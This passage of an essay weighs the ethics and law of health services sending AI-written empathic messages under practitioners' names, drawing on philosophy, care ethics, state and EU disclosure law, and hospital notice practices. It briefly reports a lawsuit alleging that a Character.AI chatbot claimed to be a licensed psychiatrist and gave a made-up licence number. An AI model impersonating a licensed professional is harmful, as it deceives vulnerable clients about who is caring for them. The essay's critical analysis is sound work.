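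Other distortions may affect the original story. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists several that philosophers have proposed, including a worry that the machine will break down and a reluctance to abandon one's family. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, ran experiments to find a version relatively free of such biases. People's answers to it gave no strong evidence for or against the theory that only mental states matter to well-being. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem for hedonists but not for desire theorists. So the thought experiment is weak evidence in Beth's case.

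Beth's case may be a better test than the machine, because she doesn't leave her family or bet her whole life on a device. If people had to choose beforehand whether to be Ana or Beth, and would then forget the choice, many would rather be Ana. Status quo bias could still play some part, because people are used to human counselling, but it is harder to blame the preference on fear of the unknown. The strength of the preference also matters. Someone who would accept an extra week of insomnia to be Ana thinks the loss is real but not enormous.

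If a letter arrived a year later offering to tell Beth something about her counsellor, she might prefer not to open it, but that wouldn't show that she had lost nothing. A widow might also prefer not to hear that her husband had had an affair, because it would be bad news.

### Sparrow and Sparrow against Coeckelbergh

*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) is about robots for frail older people, but most of its argument also applies to Beth. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that robots feel no concern, so a person who feels that a robot cares about her is mistaken, though she may well be happier as a result. But most people want to have friends and to be loved, and a false belief that they have these things doesn't satisfy that desire, so the illusion does nothing for their interests. In Sparrow and Sparrow's view, anyone who sets out to create such an illusion, even to make people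 happy, treats them as objects to manipulate.

The Sparrows also explain why a person's attention can matter in dealings much less intimate than counselling. When an old woman tells her cleaner where she wants the armchair, she gets the chair moved and has her wishes taken seriously by another human being. A robot could move the chair just as well, but she would lose that human attention, which the Sparrows think she needs for her self-respect.

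Some of this is overstated. They call it a minor moral failure not to see the world as it is, which is harsh on Beth, who had good reason to believe what she did. They also say that robots that please people by deceiving them are harming them. Beth is better off than she would have been with no help, so "harm" is too strong, unless the software replaced a counsellor she would otherwise have had. More accurately, she got less than she thought she was getting, and less than Ana got.

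Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, replies to the Sparrows. He agrees that good care includes human carers but denies that it must always be free of deception. He would let carers use deception in small doses with people who can no longer judge what is best for them, such as someone who takes a robot pet for a real one. This exception, like the case for therapeutic lies in dementia care, doesn't cover Beth.

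His other point is more relevant to text counselling. He thinks the Sparrows rely on a contrast between the real world and a fake, "virtual" one, and he denies that technology creates a second world. People who talk online still have bodies and still talk to each other, and many move easily between online and offline life. Future old people will have lived like this for decades and may well demand to stay connected. He is right that Ana's care is just as real when it reaches her by phone. But Beth falsely believes that Joan read her messages, which is a different mistake from taking a virtual counsellor for a physical one.

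Coeckelbergh worries more about disengagement. He would ask whether any device draws people into attentive dealings with each other or separates them. Paro, a robotic seal for care homes, can bring people together because residents gather round and talk about it. The service's software does badly on this test because it leaves Joan with no dealings with Beth.

An essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes a more radical reply to critics of robot care. It argues that nobody has direct access to another person's inner life and that we infer it from behaviour, so a robot that behaved exactly like a good carer could do a carer's job. The author doubted that robots would manage this soon, but Beth's software has done so in text.

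The argument doesn't remove the difference between Ana and Beth, though. We may know about other people's concern only through their behaviour, but the two are still different things. Much of what Beth believed was also about ordinary facts rather than anyone's inner life, such as whether Joan opened a message on Tuesday, which the service could check in its records.

### Empathy that never tires

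Psychologists who defend AI empathy tend to leave these questions aside. *In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 article by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, considers what AI's expressions of empathy do for the people who receive them, and leaves open whether AI can really empathise. People get tired of empathising, avoid strangers' troubles, favour their own group and bend rules to benefit someone they feel for. ChatGPT did none of this in the researchers' own trials. The trials were informal and used an early model, but the human limits are well known from other evidence. A man who writes to a tired counsellor at four in the morning may get less from her than Beth got from software.

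They still don't defend what the service did to Beth. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without transparency, and they think it unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. Their own evidence suggests that empathic AI doesn't have to. People get absorbed in television characters they know are fictional, and some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, feel genuine affection for it even though they know it is software.

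The more serious argument on this side is about access. Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the article, has urged people to consider what AI companions could offer the lonely. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) introduces an interview with him by pointing out that people with money can pay for psychotherapy and people with loving friends have someone to talk to. Many people have neither. If Joan has time for twenty clients and two hundred write in, software may be the only way for the rest to get an answer this month.

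The Sparrows think it is unfair to present the choice as robots or nothing. They would ask older people whether they prefer robots to other plausible arrangements, such as shorter visits from a human carer or more public spending on care. Sparrow adds in his later paper that people can choose only from what is on offer. He also doubts that care homes would spend their savings from robots on more human contact, since they are under constant pressure to cut costs. These points bear on how a country should plan its services, but they are not much use to someone whose husband died last week.

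Access is a good reason to use the software, but the service could usually use it openly. Secrecy helps only those who would refuse AI if they knew about it and then get no help. Beth might have closed the chat and spent the summer alone, in which case the deception did more for her than honesty would have. But the service had no way of knowing this, and it decided for all its clients at once. Some of them would have chosen to join the waiting list for Joan or confide in a sister instead, and might have been glad they did.

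### Perry, Noddings and care as a relation

Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, later explained that the article was meant less to promote AI than to defend it against critiques he considered mistaken. He credits the original critique to Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote two arguments she made in 2023. One is that people who know that AI produced the words can't feel that anybody shares their pain or joy. The other, a version of the argument from effort, is that human empathy is finite, so giving it to someone shows that the person matters.

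Perry's first argument concerns people who know about the AI, so it doesn't apply to Beth, who doesn't know about it. Perry's second argument applies awkwardly, because Beth mistakenly takes the replies as a sign that she matters to Joan.

Tagesson and Stenseke answer that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doubts that it is genuine. They intend this to defend AI, whose empathy people might be wrong to dismiss, but it counts against the service. By the same reasoning, a client's belief that she is receiving empathy can't make up for its absence. Tagesson and Stenseke have a better answer to Perry's point about scarcity. In one study, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another social group. People wouldn't value such a hug less just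 because the person giving it believed her empathy was unlimited.

Other critics hold that empathy requires emotion. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that AI may become very good at recognising what someone feels but has no feelings of its own, so a reply that claims to share the person's feelings is untruthful. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, this standard is stricter than the usual medical one, which defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI can plausibly do both. By the medical definition, Beth received as much empathy as Ana. But Beth also thought that Joan was sorry for her, which was false under either definition.

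Care ethics gives the most direct account of the difference between the two women. Nel Noddings, the American philosopher who set out one of its best-known versions in *Caring* (1984), describes care as a relation between two people. The carer attends closely to the other person and for a while treats that person's needs as reasons for her own actions. The other person recognises this and responds, perhaps only by cheering up or getting on with her plans. A caring relation exists only if both do their part, as Ana and Joan did. Beth did her part, but nobody was doing the carer's, so nobody was glad when she wrote in August that she had finally slept through the night.

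A counsellor who never hears that a client is sleeping again has lost one of the better parts of her job. Vallor (2011) argues in *Carebots and caregivers* that caring is good for the people who do it, and that machines can deprive them of this good or, in other settings, help them sustain it.

Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, makes an argument that fits Beth better than Perry's earlier ones. She thinks people value empathy partly for what it predicts, since someone who takes trouble over you now is likely to be there later. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy predicts closeness and future commitment, and that this signal weakens when empathy takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced.

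Ana rightly expects that Joan will remember her if she has a bad Christmas and rings the service. Beth expects the same, but Joan would have to look her up. Beth never makes that call in the story, so her mistake does her no harm. But like a homeowner whose insurance lapsed during a year without a fire, she had less protection than she thought and was lucky not to need it.

### When a practitioner reads and signs

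Most of this changes if Joan reads Beth's messages and signs AI drafts in reply (level 3). Then a person has listened to Beth and decided how to answer her. Joan hears the news in August and will remember Beth at Christmas. *Why care resists coding* makes a similar distinction. It objects chiefly to AI that replaces part of the clinician's relationship with the patient, and regards AI that supports clinicians as potentially compatible with ordinary care, as long as they remain answerable for interpretation and communication.

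Beth would still overestimate how long Joan had spent on each reply and how many of the words were Joan's. This might matter to her a good deal if she kept the messages and reread them, but it is a much smaller mistake than thinking someone was there when nobody was.

Being answerable doesn't guarantee any of this, since Joan could approve drafts she has barely read. A rough test is whether she would know about the husband and the sleepless nights if Beth rang her. She would if she had been paying attention, whoever drafted the replies, but not if she had only been clicking "send".

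### What other people lose

Even if Beth lost nothing, other clients might. They also read warm messages as evidence that somebody cares about them, and undisclosed AI makes that evidence less reliable.

An example with invented numbers shows how a drafting tool can make warm messages less informative. Suppose that half of all practitioners are concerned about a given client. The concerned ones send her a warm message 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time. When she gets a warm message, the chance that its sender is concerned is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If everyone then uses a drafting tool and both groups send warm messages 95% of the time, the chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95), or 50%. That is the same as before any message arrived, so an equally warm message is no longer evidence that its sender is concerned.

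While nobody knows about the tool, clients keep assuming something like the old 75% and trust some practitioners too much. Once its use becomes known, they have reason to discount every warm message, including those practitioners wrote without help. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Perry's warning that the more we rely on AI, "the more our words risk feeling hollow". The human counsellors on the Indian helpline already had to assure some clients that they weren't software.

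The damage is limited because warm words were never the only evidence of concern. A visit, or a later question about how someone is managing, will still show it. If AI-written messages were reliably labeled, clients could also continue to treat unlabeled ones as a person's own words.

Some of the loss occurs even if the client never finds out. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless empathy will think less of the more restrained human kind. A client who knows she is using AI can at least allow for that when she judges a human counsellor. Beth thinks Joan answered her warmly at any hour for six months, so her next counsellor, who is human and sometimes curt, will seem cold.

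*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, a preprint, argues more broadly in its abstract that people will stop seeking empathy from one another, and stop giving it, because AI is always available and asking a person is often an imposition. Hidden AI should discourage people less from seeking empathy, since clients like Beth believe they are asking a person. But it could discourage staff just as much from giving it, because they know the software will answer if they don't.

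### One secret act and a rule of secrecy

Most of these wider losses disappear if the case is small enough. Suppose an exhausted nurse, just once, sends a grieving client an AI-written message without reading it. The client feels better and nobody finds out. A single message can't change what warm messages mean in general. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and this could be an example.

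But nurses on other wards are just as tired that night, and a reason that is good enough for this nurse is good enough for them. If they all act on it, warm messages do lose their meaning, even though each nurse can truthfully say that hers made no difference.

A health service can't appeal to Sidgwick's exception, because it makes rules for everyone. Suppose each client has only a one in a thousand chance of finding out in a given year. A service with 20,000 clients should then expect about 20 discoveries a year, and any of those clients may tell the others or ring a newspaper. The staff and the software supplier also know. So a manager can't promise that every client will stay unaware, as a philosopher can stipulate for Beth.

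A rule of secrecy also works only while clients don't know about it. Some rules that permit deception still work when people know about them. Everybody knows that friends may lie about a surprise party, and hardly anyone wants to abolish the practice. A service could ask its clients whether they feel the same way about hidden AI, without revealing who wrote any particular message. The Sparrows propose a suitable method for questions about robots in aged care, the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people spend time on a question, consult experts with different views and then vote. Since most people say in surveys that they want to be told about AI in their care, they would probably vote against secrecy.

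## What do laws and professional codes require?

Most clients want to know about AI in their care, but few laws would require anyone to tell a widow that software drafted her nurse's condolence. Legislators have concentrated on AI that talks to clients directly and AI that records them. When software only drafts words for a practitioner to send, California and the European Union require no notice if a human has reviewed the draft. Illinois, by contrast, seems to forbid therapists to use AI drafts for emotional support at all.

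### When AI talks to the client

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act in July. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the delay covers the rules for "high-risk" systems, which now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Breaking the disclosure duty can cost a company up to €15 million, or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover if that is more.

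Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), makers can't hide the disclosure in the terms and conditions or rely on a general statement that a website uses AI. A system that talks to people in emotional distress will probably have to remind them more than once that it is AI, and it must say so whenever someone asks. Counselling software that answers "No, I'm a person" would therefore break the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

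American rules differ by state. Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Pluribus News' *States crack down on AI therapy* reported that Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapists in 2025. Five more states have since passed restrictions, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

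Most of these laws target openly artificial chatbots, but some would also cover software that replies under a human name (level 5). According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, California's AB 489, passed in 2025, forbids developers and deployers of AI systems to state or imply that a licensed health professional provides the output. If Joan is a licensed counsellor, the service implied this by signing her name to replies to Beth that Joan had not read.

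Regulators are also trying older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, because one of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* explains that the state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, so it can seek an order to stop without proving that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim by the summer. If Pennsylvania wins, a service like Joan's would find it harder to defend itself by pointing out that Beth got better.

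### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. When they use generative AI to produce a message about a client's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. In a phone call, the client must hear it at the start and again at the end.

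AB 3030's requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified practitioner has "read and reviewed" the message. The nurse who reads the AI draft, changes one line and sends it has complied with the law without telling the widow that AI was involved.

The statute sets a low bar for review. It doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a clinic to keep any record of the review. The reviewer needn't change a word, and one clinician could approve a condolence that goes out under another's name. However, an unlicensed assistant's approval doesn't count, which rules out one of the shortcuts that a physician in the California interviews worried about.

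An earlier version of the California Legislature's *CA AB3030* covered tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", which is close to a definition of level 3. An amendment also limited the disclaimer to messages involving clinical information, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024).

For condolences, AB 3030's limit to clinical information may matter more than its exemption for messages a person has read. The law defines clinical information as information relating to a patient's health status, and "I was so sorry to hear about your husband" contains nothing about the widow's health. A clinic could probably send that message without a disclaimer even if nobody had read it.

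California nearly adopted stricter rules for therapy. SB 903 would have banned AI from providing or advertising therapy and set standards for professionals who use AI, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

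### The EU's rule on signed drafts

The duty in Article 50 applies only when a person interacts with AI directly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people aren't interacting directly with AI when, for example, customer service staff use it to help write to them. Services that mix AI and human replies must disclose the AI ones, unless humans acting as "the main interlocutors" have properly reviewed and sent them. The nurse's condolence therefore needs no notice. If she got it from an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot's maker has to inform only her, and she already knows she is using AI.

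The word "properly" could be important. The guidelines warn companies not to avoid disclosure merely because a human might step in, so a clinic whose staff could read the drafts but seldom do would not be exempt. The guidelines don't define proper review of a private message, but they do define human review for a different duty, which covers published text on matters of public interest. For that duty, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, and a spell-check or cursory approval isn't enough. If regulators applied that standard to clinics, a nurse who approved drafts at a glance would not meet it.

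The duty to label published text doesn't reach the condolence itself, because the guidelines exclude private correspondence, including letters written for professional purposes.

Article 50 also requires makers of generative AI, with some exceptions, to put a machine-readable mark in the text it produces and to provide a way of detecting the mark. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In principle, a suspicious widow could check her nurse's message for a mark, if the mark survived the nurse's editing and being sent through the portal, but a client with no suspicions wouldn't think to check.

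### Illinois and emotional support

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is much stricter, but it covers only therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes and finding referrals. Supplementary support can't involve therapeutic communication, which the act defines to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

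On the most natural reading of the Illinois statute, a therapist can't have AI draft a condolence to a client, even if she edits it carefully and the client agrees. The statute permits therapists to use AI only for the two kinds of support, and comforting a client is neither. But its list of specific prohibitions mentions only AI that interacts with clients "directly", and therapists may use AI-generated treatment plans that they have reviewed and approved. It would be odd to allow those plans but not an AI-drafted condolence, so a court may have to decide.

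The statute covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other professions, but excludes physicians and peer supporters. Koko's volunteers would be exempt, and so would the widow's nurse, unless she were an advanced practice psychiatric nurse providing therapy. If Hope's therapist had worked in Illinois under this law, her message about the dog would probably have broken it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

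Colorado and Maine copied the Illinois approach in 2026. Vermont's approach is closer to California's. Mental health professionals there may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if they review and approve any services, according to Manatt Health. Nevada's law, like Illinois's, restricts human therapists as well as chatbots, allowing therapists to use AI mainly for administrative tasks.

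Texas may be the exception among states that rely on human review. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires practitioners to notify clients when they use an AI system in relation to a health care service or treatment, normally by the day the care begins. This requirement could cover drafting tools. But the notice has to tell the client that she is interacting with AI, which describes using a chatbot much better than it describes reading a letter that a nurse drafted with AI.

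### When AI records a session

Some state laws protect what clients say in recorded therapy sessions. In Illinois, a therapist who wants AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and why, and get the client's written consent. The client can withdraw consent later, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Colorado has a similar rule. In Maine, therapists must also explain how the tool will store the session data, whether anyone will use the data for training, and how it will be deleted when therapy ends.

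Outside therapy, Louisiana and Rhode Island now require practitioners to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit, as Manatt Health reports.

These laws tend to require disclosure where deception is less of a worry. A client is seldom deceived about who typed up her notes (level 1), yet that use triggers some of the firmest duties to tell her. She is much more likely to be wrong about who wrote a condolence, but the law usually doesn't require anyone to tell her. The difference makes sense if the laws are meant to protect privacy, since a recording captures things the client may never want a company to hold, but recording laws don't do much for a client whose complaint is about authorship.

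### Professional codes

A professional code can bind a practitioner where no statute does. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association binds its members, and many state licensing boards enforce it, so a psychologist can lose her licence for a serious breach. The code requires informed consent to therapy, but it predates generative AI. The association's 2025 guidance on AI is advisory rather than binding. It recommends that psychologists explain an AI tool's purpose, risks and benefits to clients and obtain their consent.

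The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) also has a binding code that requires its members to obtain informed consent. In AAMFT's *AI in the Therapy Room*, family therapist Mudita Rastogi describes a woman she calls Dina, who discovered that her new therapist was prompting an AI during sessions to improve his or her responses. The therapist apologised and said that no recording or protected health information was involved, but Dina felt misled, wondered why the therapist couldn't manage without AI, and ended the therapy. Rastogi thinks the therapist should have been fully open about using AI and obtained written consent first, if the therapist's licence and local law allowed this use at all. Her article is one member's opinion and not part of the code.

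Doctors have more guidance than rules on disclosing AI use. The American Medical Association adopted policy principles in 2023 that favour disclosure when AI directly affects a patient's care and when generative AI has produced health content, but these principles are not law. The Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance on AI in April 2024, which the Medical Board of California cited while considering AB 3030. The federation can only advise state boards, which have the power to discipline doctors.

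Licensing authorities can also write binding rules. Texas has one for behaviour analysts, therapists who often work with autistic children. The analysts must personally review all AI-assisted treatment materials, verify that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and document this in the client's file. California's exemption does not require such documentation.

In the UK, the General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council require honesty from every registered doctor and nurse, and doctors must make sure that their professional communications aren't false or misleading. A nurse who denied using AI when a client asked would clearly breach this duty of honesty. Philosophers disagree about whether she would mislead the client by saying nothing. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking, services should be open with patients about its use, but this is only guidance,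 and it covers recording rather than drafted messages.

### The condolence under each rule

The table shows how the main rules apply to the nurse's condolence message, first if she reads and sends the draft herself, and then if software sends it in her name without anyone reading it.

| Rule | Binding? | Nurse reads and sends the draft | Software sends it unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Yes | No notice | Probably no notice, as it isn't about the widow's health |
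| California AB 489 | Yes | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Illinois therapy act | Yes | Doesn't cover her, but a therapist probably couldn't use the draft | Doesn't cover her, but forbidden for a therapist |
| Texas AI act | Yes | Unclear | Notice probably required |
| EU Article 50 | Yes | No notice if she reviews it properly | Notice required |
| State recording laws | Yes | Don't apply | Don't apply |
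| UK nursing and medical standards | Yes, for registered staff | Honesty required, but no clear duty to mention AI | Hard to reconcile with honesty |
| American Medical Association principles | No | Favour disclosure for health content, which a condolence may not be | The same |

Under most of these rules, the nurse who reads the draft can lawfully stay silent about the AI, but that doesn't make it right. Neither AB 3030 nor Article 50 stops a clinic from telling clients more than it has to.

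### Does the exemption rest on safety alone?

California's AB 3030 requires health care providers to disclose when generative AI writes a message about a client's health, unless a licensed practitioner reviews it. The reviewer doesn't have to be the person who signs the message. These rules make sense if the aim is to catch errors such as a wrong dose. But clients are most likely to care who chose the words when a message contains nothing clinical to check, and the law doesn't cover those messages.

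The EU's stated aims are wider. The European Commission lists deception and impersonation among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, and mentions human dignity as well as safety. Its exemption also fits those aims better than California's does, because the human who reviews the message must be the person the client is dealing with. If the nurse reviews the draft properly, the widow is right to believe that her nurse read the news and decided how to answer, though she is still mistaken about who wrote the reply.

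Illinois law protects human authorship more than its stated purpose requires. The statute is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy, and a therapist who edits an AI draft is still qualified. Colorado's legislators had a similar worry. State representative Gretchen Rydin defended the state's law by saying that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy, Digital Health Insights reports. Neither purpose explains very well why a therapist shouldn't use a sentence written by AI.

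There is a good practical case for exempting reviewed messages. A practitioner who signs a draft remains answerable for it, and the exemption gives clinics a reason to review drafts, because doing so lets them omit the disclaimer. The disclaimer could also be inaccurate. AB 3030's version states that AI generated the message, which is unfair to a nurse who rewrote most of it. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, people rated advice from a human and AI together no better than advice from AI alone.

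People also stop reading notices when there are too many. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks for notices in proportion to the context. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues argue that telling patients about every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. According to the Greenwall Foundation's summary of their proposal, the duty to tell patients about a tool should depend on its risk of physical harm and on how far patients can act on the information. Health services should still be open about AI at the organisational level and involve patients in decisions about it.

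Mello's first test is the wrong one for a condolence. It gives a clear answer, since a condolence can hardly injure anyone, but the widow's interest in knowing who wrote the message has nothing to do with physical harm. Mello's second test is more useful. The widow needs to know who wrote the message to make modest choices, such as asking the nurse to write to her personally or relying less on the message as evidence of how the nurse feels.

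Notice fatigue is a much stronger reason against labeling every message than against telling clients once that the clinic uses AI drafts. The argument from responsibility has a different weakness. When someone takes responsibility for a message, the client knows whom to blame if it is wrong, but an AI-written condolence may contain no mistake.

The exemption also depends on clinicians reading the drafts, which clients and regulators can't see them do. In the pilots, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used, which is decent evidence that they read them. As drafts improve, an unedited message could mean either that the nurse read it and found nothing to change or that she never read it. A rule like the one for Texas's behaviour analysts would help with this, though staff who tick a box all day soon start ticking it without looking.

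A legislature could keep the exemption for refill notices and test results and remove it for messages meant mainly to comfort. The Illinois definition of therapeutic communication shows that legislators can single out emotional support in a statute. But many portal messages combine information with comfort, such as a biopsy result followed by two sentences of sympathy, and the practitioner may have written only the result herself.

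## What should a health service tell its clients, and how?

Telling clients about AI respects them, but it can make the same help feel worse. In the label experiments, people usually found a message slightly less warm when they believed AI had written it. A manager who adds a line about software to the nurse's condolence is being honest with the widow, but the message may comfort her less.

Cavalier and colleagues measured a small drop in satisfaction at Duke but concluded that it did not justify a health system staying silent about AI. Bruce reported in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (2026) that health leaders were still debating the question that September.

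Most clients don't know how their clinics use AI. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two American surveys from 2026. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults, 16% said that their doctors or other practitioners had used AI in their care, 37% thought this had never happened and 46% didn't know. In the American Medical Association's survey, 72% of physicians named at least one way they used AI in their practices. The figures needn't match, because a physician who uses AI doesn't use it for every client, but a clinic can hardly assume that its clients know it uses AI.

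### Ask, tell or neither

Michelle Mello and two Stanford colleagues, Char and Xu, published a framework in 2025 for deciding when to tell clients about an AI tool and when to ask their permission. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides, presents it as two questions:

- How great is the risk of physical harm? This depends on the risk the tool poses, how likely its errors are to reach clients, and how serious the harm could be.
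- Does the client have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency? She might opt out, or she might change her behaviour in ways that promote her interests.

The more a tool could hurt a client, and the more she could do about it, the stronger the case for telling her about it or asking for her consent. Mello gives a sample consent form for an AI scribe, which records a visit and drafts the notes. A client can easily refuse a scribe, or accept it and keep some things to herself. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) suggests that many would withhold information, especially about mental and sexual health. That protects their privacy, but it may also keep their doctors from learning something important.

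When a service tells clients about its use of AI, Mello recommends covering six things: that it uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the service thinks it improves care, how the service monitors it, and what choices the client has. All six would fit in a leaflet, but adding them to a two-line message about a refill would more than double its length.

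The framework covers only tools that a human oversees because, according to the researchers quoted by Stanford Health Policy, autonomous AI is rare in health care. It therefore gives no guidance on AI that replies alone under a human name. Its two questions also leave out the value of knowing, for its own sake, whether AI is involved.

In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) argue that some people value knowing about AI even if they can't refuse it. They interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at a New Jersey hospital network. On a five-point scale, participants agreed strongly that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so the averages may not hold for other clients. Still,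 the results support treating the wish to know about AI separately from the wish to refuse it.

Stein and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure, based on risk. For low-risk tools, a written notice is enough, for instance on the clinic's website. For intermediate-risk tools, such as an AI scribe, the client should be able to say yes or no after a short explanation. High-risk tools require full informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Intermediate-risk tools also require this if refusing them could leave the client worse off.

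An AI-drafted condolence would probably fall in the lowest tier, because the tiers depend mainly on clinical risk, how independently the AI acts and how sensitive the data are. An earlier framework, by Rose and Shapiro, has a similar problem. Rose told Kusterbeck that clinicians may not need to tell patients about a tool that doesn't change their care. That is reasonable for software that checks a prescription, but it could also exempt a condolence, which doesn't affect anyone's care plan. A service using any of these frameworks could also ask whether the client would value a message much less if she knew how the practitioner had produced it.

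### What San Diego and Duke tell clients

UC San Diego Health was one of the first two sites to put GPT into Epic's record system. In Lee, Murray and Longhurst's *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, Christopher Longhurst, UC San Diego Health's chief clinical and innovation officer, explains how the tool works. A clinician who sees a draft can click one button to edit it or another to start a blank message. There is deliberately no button for sending the draft immediately. If the clinician edits the draft, the software automatically adds a notice to the message.

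According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, the notice reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Some members of the hospital's AI committee doubted that the notice was necessary, because clinicians already use other shortcuts in their documentation, and worried that mentioning AI could alarm patients. The committee decided to disclose anyway. Its leaders reasoned that AI-assisted replies may differ from a doctor's usual style, and that patients who noticed might question whether the replies were authentic.

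The risk of discovery will become a weaker reason for disclosure as AI gets better at imitating each doctor's style. A clinic that had no other reason could then drop the notice. The hospital's other reason, that being open with clients earns their trust, doesn't depend on how well the software writes.

Longhurst reports a lot of positive feedback, and says the other four University of California sites follow the same practice. He says it inspired California's disclosure law. The law exempts messages that a licensed practitioner has reviewed, so San Diego tells its clients more than the law requires. He considers the approach imperfect because hospitals use AI in too many ways to announce each one. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, ask professional organisations to help write national guidelines.

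Duke looked for wording that clients would like. Clinicians and experts in patient experience wrote five notices intended to disclose the AI while keeping clients comfortable with it, and 893 people ranked them. The shortest notice received the most first-place rankings, with 33%: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke decided to adopt it.

Other health systems did not tell patients that AI had drafted their doctors' messages. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* names NYU Langone, the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and Stanford Health Care, citing The New York Times' 2024 report. Stanford did disclose some AI use. In Anchorage Daily News' *Should you trust an AI-assisted doctor?* (2024), a reporter visits a Stanford doctor who asks before he lets an AI scribe record the appointment. The same doctor also uses AI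 to draft replies to patients' messages.

Clinicians who oppose routine notices have a serious worry about overload. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to want patients told when clinicians use AI for diagnosis, treatment plans or portal messages. Physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. But patients rarely have any beliefs about sutures, while they tend to believe that the person who signed a letter wrote it, so silence about AI can leave them with a false belief.

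### Can a comforting notice still inform?

A doctor who has to tell a man that he has cancer should think about how to say it, as long as the man leaves knowing that he has cancer. Likewise, a health service can word a notice about AI gently, as long as clients come away knowing that AI is involved in their care.

Duke's notice may mislead clients, because it says that Dr. T. wrote the message even if AI wrote it and Dr. T. changed one line. "Automated tools" could mean a spell-checker, and a client who read it that way would still believe that her doctor had chosen the words. The notice is accurate when the doctor has rewritten most of the draft, but the client can't tell from the wording whether that happened. Duke's respondents said which notice they preferred, but the survey didn't test what they understood from it. However, the notice is short, so people are more likely to read it, and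 many clients in 2026 can probably guess what the tools are.

San Diego's wording is better because it discloses that software generated some of the text. But it doesn't mention AI either, so a client might think the text came from a standard template. It also goes out whenever the clinician clicks the edit button, so a client can be told that she edited a draft when she only read it.

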